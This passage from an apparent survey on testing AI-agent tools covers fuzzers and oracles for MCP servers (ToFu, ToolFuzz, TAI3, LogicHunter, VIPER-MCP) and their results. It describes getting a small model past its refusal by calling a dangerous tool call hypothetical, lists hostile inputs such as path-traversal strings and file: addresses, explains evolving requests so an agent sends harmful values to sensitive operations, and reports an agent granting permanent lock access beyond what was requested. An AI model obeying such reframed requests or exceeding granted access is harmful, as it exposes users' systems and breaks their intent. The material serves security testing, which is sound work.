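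Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without a specification. Some of those relied only on the model's own knowledge, which leaves little to check a disputed verdict against. Mughal and Bilal also point out that "LLM as a judge" only describes how an oracle reaches a verdict. The term covers both a model that compares a tool's behaviour with its written description and one that goes by its general impression, but the first has better grounds for its verdict.

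### From a description to a set of tests

ToFu, the fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues built for MCP servers, relies on the tool's description and treats every argument that fits the schema as potentially hostile. To show why, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to repeat the text of a dangerous tool call, and it refused. When they called the request hypothetical and asked for only the quoted text, the model produced the call and the orchestrator ran it with the attacker's arguments. They reproduced the behaviour with six orchestrators. A newer model might well refuse more often, but the orchestrator still could not determine where the arguments came from.

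ToFu tests a tool in six steps:

1. It converts the tool's name, description and input schema into a common format, including any fields nested inside objects and lists.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads this metadata and picks relevant checks from a prepared set of 74. Each check defines which arguments it applies to, which hostile inputs to try, what property should hold and what evidence can show a violation. The model can't add checks of its own.
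3. In a second request, the model writes about 11 seeds aimed at the chosen checks.
4. A harness, the code that feeds inputs to the tool, mutates one or more arguments and fills the others with values that fit the schema.
5. Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, runs the calls. Coverage decides which inputs to keep as seeds, and the checks decide which runs were failures.
6. For each violation, ToFu saves the call, the check that fired and the evidence.

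Most of the checks come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Of the 74 checks, 11 run on every call, 35 run whenever their evidence appears (for example, when the tool opens a file), 27 run only if the model picks them, and one never runs. The model picked three checks per tool on average.

### The check on file paths

ToFu has 21 tracers, which intercept calls to sensitive Python functions such as those that open a file, start a process or make a network connection. When `read_note` opens a file, a tracer records the path, and the check works out whether that path leads outside the permitted folder. It first converts both the path and the folder to canonical form, which is an absolute path with every `..` and every symbolic link resolved. (A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another location.) It then computes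 the route from the folder to the file. In simplified Python:

```python
root   = os.path.realpath("/srv/notes")
target = os.path.realpath(opened_path)
route  = os.path.relpath(target, root)
escaped = route.split(os.sep)[0] == ".."
```

If the route begins by going up a level, the file is outside. Here are five paths that `read_note` might open, where `/srv/notes/link` is a symbolic link to `/etc`:

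| Path opened | Canonical path | Route from `/srv/notes` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/notes/plan.txt` | `/srv/notes/plan.txt` | `plan.txt` | Inside |
| `/srv/notes/2026/../plan.txt` | `/srv/notes/plan.txt` | `plan.txt` | Inside |
| `/srv/notes/../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `../../etc/passwd` | Outside |
| `/srv/notes/../notes-old/plan.txt` | `/srv/notes-old/plan.txt` | `../notes-old/plan.txt` | Outside |
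| `/srv/notes/link/hosts` | `/etc/hosts` | `../../etc/hosts` | Outside |

Simpler checks get some of these wrong. Searching for `..` would flag the second, which is harmless, and miss the last, which is harmful. Testing whether the canonical path starts with the text `/srv/notes` would wrongly accept the fourth, because `/srv/notes-old` starts with the same characters. Tools often make these mistakes in their own checks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists tools that don't check paths at all, tools that check them without resolving links first, and tools that follow links without validation.

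The tracer reports what the tool did, so it can catch a violation even if the call later returns an error. The permitted folder depends on the installation, so ToFu takes it from the tester's configuration. If the tester enters the wrong folder, ToFu will give wrong verdicts.

### Judging a tool from its replies

Tracers run only inside Python programs. Most of ToFu's candidates in a typical run came from JavaScript servers (267 of 436 in one case), where the fuzzer has to work from the input and the reply. Here ToFu looks for a combination of two things: the input is hostile according to one of the checks, and the tool accepted it. In symbols, a violation is

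V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E),

where x is the input, V(x) means that a check considers it hostile, T(x) is the tool's result and E is any other evidence, such as a network connection.

Some tools are supposed to accept strange input, so the model that picks the checks also writes a rule for each check of this kind. It has three options:

- The tool must return an error, and any successful reply is a violation.
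- The tool may return successfully, but only with a harmless value from a list, such as an empty result.
- The tool may accept the input, so ToFu reports nothing. This suits a program that extracts data from arbitrary text, for example.

Ananto and colleagues illustrate this with `screenshot-page`, a JavaScript tool that takes the address of a web page and returns an image of it. The model selected eight checks and specified that the tool should reject any address that failed one. Its nine seeds included addresses on the server's own machine and `file:///etc/passwd`, which refers to a local file. The tool correctly rejected seeds that weren't web addresses at all. But it accepted the `file:` address and returned a picture of the file with the message "Screenshot captured successfully!" The team replayed the call by hand and found that the tool could also show the contents of directories.

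This evidence is weaker than evidence from a tracer, because a tool can accept a hostile string and do nothing harmful with it. If `read_note` accepted `2026/../plan.txt`, a check for path tricks in the input would probably flag the call, even though the path leads to a file inside the folder. Of ToFu's 508 candidates, 326 had direct evidence of a dangerous operation or of hostile text in the output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool had accepted an input it should have rejected.

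### The bugs that ToFu found

The team fuzzed the tools in the 273 servers that had returned at least one successful result, and reviewed every candidate by hand.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates, in 147 servers | 508 |
| Judged not vulnerable | 103 |
| Duplicates | 152 |
| Reproducible bugs, in 118 servers | 253 |

43% of the servers had at least one bug. The bugs affected 343 tools, as one bug can affect several. The 273 servers contain 3,405 tools, but each full run of the fuzzer executed only about 1,500 of them. The affected tools therefore make up 10% of the tools in the dataset, but about 23% of those that ToFu could test.

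| Type of bug | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Repeats markup from its input without making it safe |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Writes line breaks from its input into a log, which can forge entries |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | 7 | Connects to internal addresses at the caller's request |
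| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents elsewhere |
| Command injection | 3 | Passes text from its input to the system as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Leaves a file behind after the call |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs (68%), and both are often minor. If `book_room` repeats a note that contains a script, the script does nothing unless a program displays the reply as a web page. Ananto and colleagues class log injection as low-impact if the log is only debugging output. The 64 path traversal bugs are more worrying because file tools usually run with all the permissions of the user who started them.

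Known vulnerabilities in MCP servers have a very different distribution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified 53 of them, and its figures imply that 27 were command injections, compared with 3 of ToFu's 253. Path traversal came second with 9. People are more likely to report a vulnerability if it lets an attacker run commands, while a fuzzer reports everything its checks cover, so neither distribution shows how common each type is.

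The team also doesn't report that any of the servers' maintainers agreed that these were bugs. The team reproduced them and read the code to work out what each server was for.

### Which parts of ToFu matter

To see what each part contributes, the team removed parts one at a time and reran ToFu for 60 seconds per tool. They didn't check these results by hand, so the numbers below are counts of unverified candidates. When the model no longer wrote the seeds, a simple program filled in the schema with known attack strings.

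| Version | Candidates | Change | Path traversal | Reflected output | Tools that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ToFu, mean of three runs | 430 | | 101 | 197 | 1,502 |
| No model-written seeds | 396 | −8% | 91 | 194 | 1,371 |
| No model selection of checks | 311 | −28% | 0 | 237 | 1,501 |
| Neither | 293 | −32% | 0 | 233 | 1,369 |
| No seeds at all | 244 | −43% | 1 | 122 | 1,258 |

Seeds matter most, but a language model doesn't have to write them. The stock of attack strings did nearly as well.

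The 28% drop understates the value of the model's choice of checks. Without it, the results contained no path traversal, and extra reports of reflected output partly offset the missing ones in the total. With no model at all, ToFu still keeps 293 candidates, about two-thirds of its total, as Ananto and colleagues note, but 289 of them are reflected output or log injection.

Choosing checks for each tool is better than running every check on every tool. Running them all didn't slow the fuzzer down, but it more than doubled the number of reports, and more than 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. It also exposed 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed. Five were in a WordPress server written in JavaScript, for which the model had picked a tracer that works only in Python.

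The tracers were important wherever they could run. Without them, the number of candidates from Python servers fell from 169 to 107, while the number from JavaScript servers barely changed.

The fuzzer reports somewhat different bugs in each run, even though the totals are stable. The three full runs used the same model output and produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Any two runs shared 75% to 81% of the candidates found by either. So if a developer fixes a bug and the next run doesn't report it, that doesn't prove the fix worked. Replaying the saved call is a much better test.

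### Running time and reach

ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs (91%) within 60 seconds per tool. The other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes. Only 34 servers got a longer run, of up to 24 hours each, so any late bugs in the other 239 would have been missed. In the longer runs, about 80% of the reproducible bugs first appeared within a minute, which is probably a fairer estimate of the share a one-minute run finds.

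Coverage also levelled off early. In the longer runs, 73% of tools reached at least 90% of their final coverage in the first minute. None of the eight tools with published coverage curves gained coverage after about an hour, although one rose from 187 to 495 units before then.

Ananto and colleagues conclude that reaching the tool's logic is a bigger problem than fuzzing time. Of the servers that other analysers flagged and ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start under the harness, hung at start-up or rejected every input at a schema, credential or format check. Another hour of fuzzing would not have helped with these servers, but a working account or a valid identifier might have let ToFu reach all of the tool's logic. ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it will usually miss bugs that depend on an earlier call.

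### Why six analysers disagree

The team ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers:

- ToolFuzz has an agent use each tool and looks for errors and wrong answers.
- VIPER-MCP traces arguments through the code to dangerous operations, then has an agent try to exploit them.
- Cisco MCP Scanner examines descriptions and code without running the tool.
- CodeQL searches the code for known patterns of weakness.
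- Claude Sonnet 5 audited each tool once and gave a verdict.

The last column below shows the overlap with ToFu expected if an analyser had picked its servers at random. ToFu flagged 118 of the 273 servers (43%), so it should have flagged about 43% of any random selection.

| Analyser | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | 40 |
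| VIPER-MCP, code analysis | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed by its agent | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 | 20 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| Any of the five | 198 | 110 | 86 |

VIPER-MCP's code analysis agrees with ToFu much more often than chance. It covers only three kinds of weakness (command injection, path traversal and SSRF), and ToFu has checks for all three. Cisco's scanner agrees with ToFu barely more often than chance, but it often looks for something else, so the low agreement doesn't mean it is a bad scanner. Many of its reports come from rules that match words for powerful abilities, such as sending email or running scripts, whether or not the tool handles its inputs safely.

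Counts for single servers differ even more. On a server for Google Workspace, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and Cisco's scanner raised 5, while ToFu reported nothing. Most of the CodeQL rules that fired weren't about tool arguments. ToFu's zero also means little, because only one of the server's tools could succeed without a Google account. On a server for Sitecore, a content management system, ToFu ran all 123 tools and only one succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of the tools from the code alone, but nobody could confirm those reports without a Sitecore installation.

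The analysers that run tools also differ in how aggressively they test them. On a server for Directus, a database application, VIPER-MCP's code analysis and ToFu both found that a tool would fetch any address it received. VIPER-MCP's agent then tried to confirm the problem with `http://example.com/resource`, but this is an ordinary public address, so the test proved nothing. ToFu sends hostile addresses directly and can try hundreds of them.

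A ranking by number of findings would therefore be meaningless. These six results show that a server with no reports from one analyser may have many from another, though how far such scanners can be trusted across the whole MCP ecosystem is a wider question.

### When is it a violation?

One tool runs AppleScript, the scripting language built into macOS. VIPER-MCP's agent sent it a command that reads the system's password file, and VIPER-MCP counted the result as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts is the tool's documented purpose. VIPER-MCP confirmed exploits on four servers where ToFu found nothing, and all four cases involved tools meant to run code or commands.

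Ananto and colleagues argue that a tool doing its job isn't a violation. This seems right as a definition of a bug in the tool, because the tool's programmer has nothing to fix. Giving such a tool to an agent that reads untrusted web pages can still be reckless, but the remedy is to restrict the agent or isolate the tool.

Other cases depend on a single word. The screenshot tool's description of its address argument is "The URL of the webpage to screenshot". The word "webpage" makes accepting a `file:` address a violation. If the programmer had written "The URL to screenshot", accepting one might have been a feature.

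Relying this heavily on tool descriptions is risky because they are often wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether descriptions matched code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of servers had at least one. The most common problem, at 35% of the mismatches, was a description that promised something the code didn't do. About a quarter involved side effects that the description left out, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Another 2,170 tools (11.3%) had no description.

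The true number of mismatches is probably higher than the system reported. Shi and colleagues checked 200 of the tools it had passed and found 5 mismatches (2.5%). At that rate, it would have missed mismatches in about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed. After allowing for the 4% of its reports that were false, roughly 13% of the tools with descriptions would have a mismatch, compared with the reported 11.2%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 5 missed mismatches.

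If a tool's description states a restriction that the programmer never intended, ToFu may report a violation that the programmer would fix by editing the description. ToFu may also miss a real bug when the description omits a restriction, because the model may not choose the check that would catch it. For `book_room`, the description "Reserve a meeting room" gives the model almost no information for choosing checks, and no general-purpose check would test whether `end` is later than `start`.

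### Letting an agent judge

Ordinary code decides whether a run counts as a failure, so a tester can inspect the rule and repeat the verdict. Ananto and colleagues stress that no language model makes this decision. But a model still chooses the checks and writes the rules on what a tool should reject, and a bad rule can produce a false report just as a bad judge can. In Mughal and Bilal's terms, code is the mechanism, but the authority comes from a model's reading of the tool's description.

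LogicHunter uses an agent as its oracle. It tests the agent frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, so its results don't carry over directly to MCP tools. Language models write the tests, each with assertions about how the framework should behave. LogicHunter treats a failed assertion only as a possible bug. Ordinary code removes duplicates and obviously broken tests, and the agent investigates the rest.

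The agent can look up the framework's source code, search its documentation and run experiments in a sandbox. It must investigate for at least five rounds before reaching a verdict, and can use at most eight. It then assigns the failure to one of six categories, three of which count as bugs: internal errors, behaviour that contradicts the documentation, and loss or corruption of data. The other three cover misuse, awkward design and poor handling of undefined inputs. LogicHunter reports a failure only if the agent classifies it as a bug in each of four independent sessions.

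In one case, a test added the same fact to a LlamaIndex data store twice and asserted that the store would keep one copy, but it kept two. The agent found code meant to prevent duplicates, which made the intention clear. It then traced the fault to the store saving facts as lists but searching for them as tuples, another Python data type, which Python never treats as equal to lists.

Long and colleagues compared their agent with simpler oracles on the 1,000 labelled failures. Precision is the share of reported bugs that were real, and recall is the share of real bugs the oracle reported. Results for the language models are averages over five runs.

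| Oracle | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure is a bug | 2.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the test and the error | 29.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.2, also shown the documentation | 29.0% | 65.7% |
| LogicHunter's agent, using GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 72.1% |

A smaller model that could investigate did far better than a larger one that couldn't, though these percentages rest on just 28 real bugs. In the run the team used for its ablations, the agent made 22 reports, of which 20 were real bugs, and missed 8. Without the rule that four sessions must agree, it made 36 reports, of which 24 were real bugs. The rule removed ten false reports but also four real bugs. Without access to code, documentation or experiments, the agent found only 10 of the 28.

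The team also tested the agent on 31 bugs that developers had already fixed. It recognised 61% of them on average, fewer than the simpler judges did. Some of these bugs need an outside service or a long series of steps to reproduce, and the agent reports a bug only when it has strong evidence.

The best evidence for LogicHunter is that developers outside the team confirmed 30 of its 40 reports and fixed 26. ToFu's 253 bugs have no comparable support, but the evidence for each is easier to check because anyone can replay the call.

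Neither coded checks nor voting by language models guarantees a low false discovery rate, the share of reported failures that prove not to be failures. Reviewers rejected 103 of ToFu's 508 candidates, or 20%. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, lets several language models vote on each result, and 74 of the 382 failures it reported were false, or 19%. The two rates are almost the same, but the targets are too different for a direct comparison.

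When real bugs are rare, an oracle can have a modest false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, even though most of its reports are false. *SmartOracle* (Srinivasan, Menzies and d'Amorim, 2026) used agents to sort reports from a fuzzer that compares JavaScript engines. The agents recognised 84% of the real bugs, with a false positive rate of 18%. At those rates, an oracle would correctly flag about 24 of the 28 real bugs in LogicHunter's 1,000 failures but wrongly flag 175 of the 972 harmless ones, so 88% of its reports would be wrong. LogicHunter's agent had a false positive rate of 0.21% on those 1,000 failures.

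The two methods could work together, though neither team tried this. ToFu's checks can judge more than 40 calls a second, and an agent that needs at least five rounds in each of four sessions could not keep up. But the agent could investigate the few hundred candidates that ToFu now leaves to human reviewers.

### Protecting the test machine

A fuzzer that looks for dangerous behaviour will sometimes cause it. Four of the servers that Ananto and colleagues tested affected the machine running the tests. The last column of the table below lists a suggested restriction to contain each problem.

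| Server | What it did during fuzzing | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| UltimateCoderMCP | Deleted files outside its workspace | A read-only file system, except for a disposable workspace |
| obsidian-mcp | Followed a generated path out of its folder of notes | The same, with no private files in view |
| tmux-mcp | Ended terminal sessions that it didn't own | A separate process space and a private temporary folder |
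| DesktopCommanderMCP | Started processes without limit | A cap on processes and memory |

The team ran each fuzzer in bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts what a process can see and change, with a read-only file system and a private temporary folder. This also stops parallel tests from interfering with each other. Even with a read-only file system, a tool that can read a password or an access key may send it over the network, so a tester should use accounts created for the test and keep real credentials off the machine.

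The hostile addresses in the seeds point at internal services, so a test with unrestricted network access could send real requests to a company's own systems. Cutting off the network would prevent this but hide bugs. A tool that tried to fetch an internal address would fail to connect and return an error, which ToFu's outcome rules would count as a correct refusal. A safer arrangement is an isolated network with a decoy server at the internal addresses that answers and records every request. A similar method works for files, whatever language the tool is written in. The tester plants a file containing a unique phrase outside the permitted folder, and if the phrase appears in a reply, the tool has read something it shouldn't have.

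## Testing tools through the agent with natural-language requests

A direct fuzzer chooses every argument itself. In ordinary use, a person writes a sentence and a language model turns it into a call, and the model may correct, drop or invent values. The fault in how `book_room` handles apostrophes would show up quickly, because "Don't move desks" is a normal note and the model would copy it. A room called "%%%%%" might expose another fault, but hardly anyone would ask for one. A failing argument matters in practice only if some plausible request makes the model write it or the value comes from an attacker.

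Some testers write natural-language requests and let the agent turn them into tool calls. This makes the search for failures harder, because the tester can change an argument only by rewording the request. Suppose the model picks the right tool for 80% of requests and then passes on an unusual value unchanged half the time. Only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of requests deliver the value, and the test finds a bug in the tool only if the tool fails on that value. The same request may also produce a different call on the next run. However, this method can find failures that fuzzing the tool directly can't, in which the agent misreads the request and sends a valid call for the wrong thing.

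### From a breaking argument to a request

Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, use a map-search tool as their running example. In simplified form, its code looks like this:

```python
def map_search(query):
    """Find places by name. Queries must start with 'query: '."""
    assert len(query) < 100, "Query is too long"
    place = query.split("query: ")[1]
    if mentions(place, ["supermarket", "coffee shop", "library", "office"]):
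        return search_buildings(place)
    return search_nature(place)
```

The description mentions the prefix but not the length limit. The prefix takes up 7 of the 99 permitted characters, which leaves 92 for the place. If the model omits the prefix, `split` returns only one piece, and the code fails when it tries to read the second.

ToolFuzz's first method looks for run-time errors like these:

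1. It runs the tool without an agent and traces what the code does to the argument, a technique called taint analysis. Here it would notice the split at "query: " and include that text in later arguments. It fills in the rest with realistic material, such as names and addresses.
2. It keeps the arguments that cause an error, including any that are too long.
3. It shows the agent's model the tool's description and asks it to call the tool with one of these arguments. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz discards the argument as unsuitable for the tool.
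4. A language model writes a user request that contains the argument.
5. The agent receives the request, and ToolFuzz saves it if the tool raises an error.

In the paper's example, the resulting request asks for places at ten postal addresses run together. Someone might paste in such a list by mistake, but it isn't a typical request. ToolFuzz checks that a request fits the tool's description, but not that a user is likely to make it.

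Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods of their own, in which GPT-4o wrote requests meant to cause errors. One method gave GPT-4o only the tool's name and description, and the other also gave it the tool's source code. The test set contained 32 public LangChain tools that need no access key and 33 tools the team wrote for the experiment.

| Method | Requests tested | Requests that caused an error | Unique errors |
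|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with description | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

These figures, like the others for ToolFuzz below, come from the first version of the paper, dated March 2025, and the agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. ToolFuzz found about as many unique errors with a sixth to a ninth of the requests. Its requests were less likely to cause an error (30%, against 39% and 34%), so its advantage must come from variety. The size of that advantage is uncertain because a tester usually finds most unique errors early and then sees the same ones again. The simpler methods may already have found nearly all of theirs after 3,000 requests.

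The methods also found different kinds of errors. ToolFuzz exposed HTTP errors in eight of the public tools, compared with five and four for the other two methods, but output-parsing errors in only three, compared with nine and ten.

Milev and colleagues describe this method as free of false positives, because every saved request made the tool raise an error. The tool's code may still be correct. When a tool refuses an overlong query, for example, the fault is in a description that doesn't mention the limit. ToolFuzz also tests the description, so a developer may be able to fix a reported error by adding one sentence to it.

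Tracing also requires access to the running code. When Ananto and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on MCP servers, each server was a separate process, so ToolFuzz couldn't trace the arguments and had to choose values by type alone.

### Comparing answers to synonymous requests

A wrong answer is harder to recognise because the tool may raise no error. ToolFuzz's second method therefore asks the same thing in several ways. A language model writes a template such as "Find [venue] near [city]" and fills the gaps with synonyms. These were the results for four such requests to the map tool:

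| Request | Argument the model wrote | Places found |
|---|---|---|
| Find grocery store near San Jose. | grocery store near San Jose | 0 |
| Find supermarket near SJ USA. | supermarket near San Jose, USA | 10 |
| Find food market near San Jose California. | food market near San Jose California | 0 |
| Find grocery market near SJ CA. | grocery market near San Jose, CA | 0 |

The code above would explain this pattern. The tool searches buildings for "supermarket", one of the four terms it handles this way, but searches natural features for "grocery store". Neither the schema nor the description mentions this rule.

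ToolFuzz applies three checks to each set of synonymous requests. The first requires the arguments the model wrote to match exactly, and the second requires the same of the tool's outputs. For the third, a language model answers the requests several times without the tool, and ToolFuzz takes the majority answer as the expected one. A model then rates how similar the agent's answer is to the expected answer, from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold. ToolFuzz reports a failure only if all three checks fail.

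This rule prevents many false reports. Two calls that differ by a comma will fail the first check, and a search engine that reorders its results will fail the second, but neither is a fault. The rule also means that ToolFuzz can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong. If an agent chose the wrong date for "next Friday" in every version of a booking request, the arguments and outputs would match and ToolFuzz would report nothing. The third check can't fix this, although Milev and colleagues present it as a remedy, because it can only suppress reports, not add them. The expected answer is also unreliable for private or changing data, since no model can determine from memory whether B-204 is free.

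Comparing runs this way is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how inputs and outputs should be related across several runs instead of specifying the correct output for each (*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, 2026, which applies the method to agents' reasoning). One such relation is that a paraphrase shouldn't change the answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests of this general kind on three language models and describes several sources of false alarms. A paraphrase may change the meaning by accident, and two different answers may both be acceptable. If software judges whether two answers mean the same thing, its errors become errors of the test oracle.

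Some tools let a tester compare results instead of wording. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how MRSQLGen does this for systems that turn questions into database queries. It rewords a question, runs the queries generated from both versions and compares the data they return, so two different queries can pass if they fetch the same rows. A tester of `book_room` could similarly reset the calendar before each request and compare the calendars afterwards, ignoring the wording of the confirmations.

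Milev and colleagues checked every reported wrong answer by hand:

| Method | Requests tested | Reported | True | False | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with description | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 | 91.6% |
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 | 46.2% |

The paper's main claim is that ToolFuzz finds 20 times as many erroneous inputs as the competing methods, but by these counts it found 41 to 57 times as many true ones. Both ratios probably exaggerate its lead. The table counts requests rather than distinct faults, and ToolFuzz deliberately produces sets of synonymous requests, so one fault can account for many of the 622. The competing methods were also weak, because their judge was given only the request and the agent's answer, with nothing to check the answer against. The 46% false-alarm rate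 is a real improvement on 91%, but a developer would still have to discard nearly half the reports.

### Whether repaired descriptions help

ToolFuzz correctly reported a fault in a LangChain tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for cancer papers from 2020 on RNA technology, and the agent returned one published in September 2024. The model had put "2020" among the search words, but PubMed has a special syntax for publication dates, which the tool's description didn't mention. After the researchers added the syntax to the description, the agent wrote a proper date range and found a paper from November 2020.

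The team also tested repairs on a larger scale. A language model rewrote the descriptions of three tools or toolkits using ToolFuzz's failing requests. For comparison, GPT-4o rewrote them without those requests. An agent using GPT-4o-mini then attempted tasks that depend on precise tool use.

| Tool | Original description | Rewritten from the description | Rewritten from description and code | Rewritten with failing requests |
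|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 19.7% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | Not tested | 68.8% |

The rewritten descriptions raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, but some of that gain came from rewriting alone. Compared with the best rewrite that didn't use failing requests, the gains were 5.0 points for the terminal, 1.5 for file management and 4.3 for GitHub. The GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so 4.3 points is about two tasks at most, which could easily be chance. The results suggest that failing requests are useful for writing documentation, but they don't establish how useful.

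### Dividing requests into classes

ToolFuzz mainly looks for faults in tools and their descriptions. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the agent does what the user meant. The system was later renamed TAI3.

TAI3 borrows equivalence partitioning from conventional testing. The tester divides possible values into classes that the program should handle alike, then tests one value from each class. TAI3 has a language model do this for every argument, under three headings. If a request is valid, the agent should carry it out. If it contains an invalid value, the agent should refuse or warn the user. If it lacks essential information, the agent should ask. For `book_room`, the result might be:

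| Argument | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| `room` | "B-204"; "204 in wing B" | "Z-204" | No room given |
| `start` | "3 November 2026"; "next Tuesday" | "31 November" | "Some time in November" |
| `end` | "5 November 2026"; "for three days" | "The day before it starts" | No end given |
| `note` | A few words; 100 characters | 300 characters | No note given |

This table has 4 × 4 = 16 classes. TAI3 writes a simple request for each, so it covers every class at least once. But it can miss hidden constraints, as the agent does, when the information it works from doesn't reveal them. From the bare `book_room` schema, for example, a language model could work out that 31 November is invalid, but not that a note has at most 100 characters.

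Existing benchmarks leave many classes untested. One agent-safety benchmark has 60 test cases for a tool that sends email, but they cover about 4 of the 35 classes that TAI3 defines for that tool.

The failures can be serious even when the tool works correctly. In one example, an agent controlled a smart lock that could grant a guest either temporary or permanent access. A user asked for weekly recurring access, which the lock didn't support, and the agent granted permanent access instead. A fuzzer calling the tool directly would have recorded an ordinary accepted call.

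### Choosing which rewordings to run

Agents often handle the simple requests correctly, so TAI3 rewords them to make mistakes more likely. A language model proposes variants and checks that each keeps the original intent. TAI3 stores successful tricks in a memory, sorted by data type and heading, for use on other tools. For example, one trick splits an amount of money across two sentences so that the agent has to add the parts.

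Running an agent is slow, so TAI3 uses a small language model to decide which variants to run first. The small model reads a variant u′ and computes how probable it finds the intended action I, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁ … Iᵢ₋₁).

A low score means that the intent is hard for the small model to infer, so TAI3 runs that variant early. Suppose the intended `end` is 5 November, which the model writes as three tokens. For "from 3 to 5 November", the model might give those tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is ln(0.648) = −0.43. For "from Tuesday the 3rd, for three days counting the first", the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so the score is ln(0.12) = −2.12 and TAI3 would run this request first.

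This ranking may put more false alarms near the top, along with more real failures. The requests whose intent is hardest to infer include those whose meaning has changed, and the language model that should filter those out is most likely to make mistakes on these hard requests.

Feng and colleagues tested 80 tool APIs with 233 parameters, covering finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. They measured the share of classes in which TAI3 provoked at least one error. The comparison method, SelfRef, also had a language model reword each request repeatedly, but without TAI3's ranking or memory. Both methods could query the agent five times per case.

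TAI3 scored higher than SelfRef in all 45 combinations of domain, heading and agent model, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points. It averaged about 64%, compared with 58% for SelfRef. Judging from the percentages, most combinations contained only 40 to 55 cases, so a gain of two points is about one extra failure. Simple rewording accounts for most of TAI3's score, and its additional steps add a modest but consistent improvement.

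A class counts as failed if any of several deliberately awkward requests causes an error, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that agents mishandle 64% of ordinary requests. The three agent models in the main comparison were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o-mini, all small and now old. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer errors in a further test, though TAI3 still found some. Feng and colleagues note that TAI3 needs a record of the agent's calls, which many commercial agents don't provide.

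### Confirming that a request reaches a sensitive operation

Code analysis can find an argument that flows into a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, but it can't show that an agent would send a harmful value there. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with evidence of whether an agent would do so.

The first phase of VIPER-MCP uses CodeQL to trace tool arguments to operations that run commands, fetch web addresses or open files. An ordinary CodeQL alert gives only a location in a file, which an agent can't call, so a second pass finds the function that contains the flow and the tool that exposes it. VIPER-MCP triggered vulnerabilities in 120 of 130 known vulnerable servers with this second pass, and in 85 without it.

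In the second phase, a language model writes requests aimed at that tool. VIPER-MCP gives them to an agent and monitors the sensitive operation inside the running server. It then scores each request on two scales from 0 to 10. The structure score measures whether the agent chose the intended tool, and the parameter score measures how far the test value got. The fitness is

F = structure score + parameter score − penalties for repeated selection.

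VIPER-MCP uses the two scores to choose what to change in a request. If the agent called the wrong tool, it rewrites the framing of the request but keeps the goal. If the agent called the right tool with a harmless value, it keeps the framing and changes the value. Using one kind of mutation for both problems reduced the number of triggered servers from 120 to 86, and choosing parent requests at random reduced it to 77.

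VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. For each, the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sensitive operation, and the operation had an observable effect. So far, 67 have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which gives them some outside support.

The comparison with other scanners is less independent:

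| Scanner | Vulnerable servers recognised, of 130 | Harmless servers flagged, of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 35 | 32 |

VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the vulnerabilities in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. According to Sun and colleagues, the ten servers it missed had vulnerability types it doesn't model, so they must be among the other 63. VIPER-MCP therefore recognised 53 of those 63, or 84%, compared with the reported 92% overall. That is still a strong result, though nobody has published the other scanners' scores on the same subset.

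### The model's own filtering

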